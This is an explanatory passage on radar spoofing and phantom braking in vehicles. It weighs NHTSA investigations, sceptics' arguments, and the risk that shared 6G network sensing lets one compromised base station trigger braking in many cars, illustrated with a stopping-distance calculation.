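There may be no confirmed crash caused by someone deceiving a radio sensor. The NHTSA documents describe suspected defects and attribute none of the braking to an attack. So many phantom braking reports arise without an attacker that ordinary error is the sensible first explanation for a new one.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because a false echo leaves no debris. NHTSA asks Daimler for stored data on braking events, such as speed, duration and force. These data would show that a truck braked, but investigators would probably need the radar's earlier measurements to tell whether the echo was forged. A dealer's failure to reproduce the fault later would not help them tell.

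Sceptics can also argue that sabotage is easy without radar expertise. Someone who wants to cause a rear-end crash can brake suddenly in front of another car, and someone who wants a traffic jam can abandon a vehicle at a junction. Equipment like MadRadar's is also expensive, although the passive objects and reflectors cost much less than a transmitter. The argument is strong for most attackers but weaker for someone who wants to repeat the attack without being identified.

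Redundant sensors also help, but the investigations give reasons for caution. Honda's system used both a camera and a radar and still drew more than a thousand complaints.

### When many vehicles share one sensor

A forged echo aimed at one car mostly affects that car and the traffic around it. Keskin, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Domain Security for 6G ISAC* that network sensing changes this by extending a car's sensing beyond the vehicle itself. A base station or roadside unit could send its measurements to cars, and an attacker who deceived or took control of it could mislead those cars without approaching each one. A phantom obstacle could then trigger emergency braking in a car that did not check the data against its own sensors.

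No experiment on traffic has tested this argument about system design, but there is better evidence for its parts. Bartoletti and colleagues put a false target into a working 5G testbed, and the I-SIG simulation showed how one source of false data can delay everyone who depends on a shared controller. But the first commercial network sensing products are for drones, so a false echo in one of them would not affect a car's brakes.

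Misleading many cars at once can cause collisions when traffic is mixed. If two cars receive the same false warning and brake together, equally hard, the gap between them does not change. But a human driver who received no warning would react late, as in the earlier example, and vehicles differ in how hard they can brake. From 30 m/s, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 56 m, while a lorry braking at 5 m/s² needs 90 m. If the lorry is 30 m behind, it hits the car at about 6 m/s even though both started braking at the same moment.

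Keskin and colleagues also describe the benefit of shared sensing. If an attacker hides an obstacle from a car's radar, a base station might still detect it and warn the car. The network could also take over some sensing when the car's own sensors fail. Whether shared sensing makes traffic safer therefore depends largely on how readily cars act on the network's reports. A car could refuse to brake hard until its own sensors confirm the obstacle, which would block most false warnings. But the network is most useful for hazards the car cannot yet detect, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and the car cannot confirm those in time.
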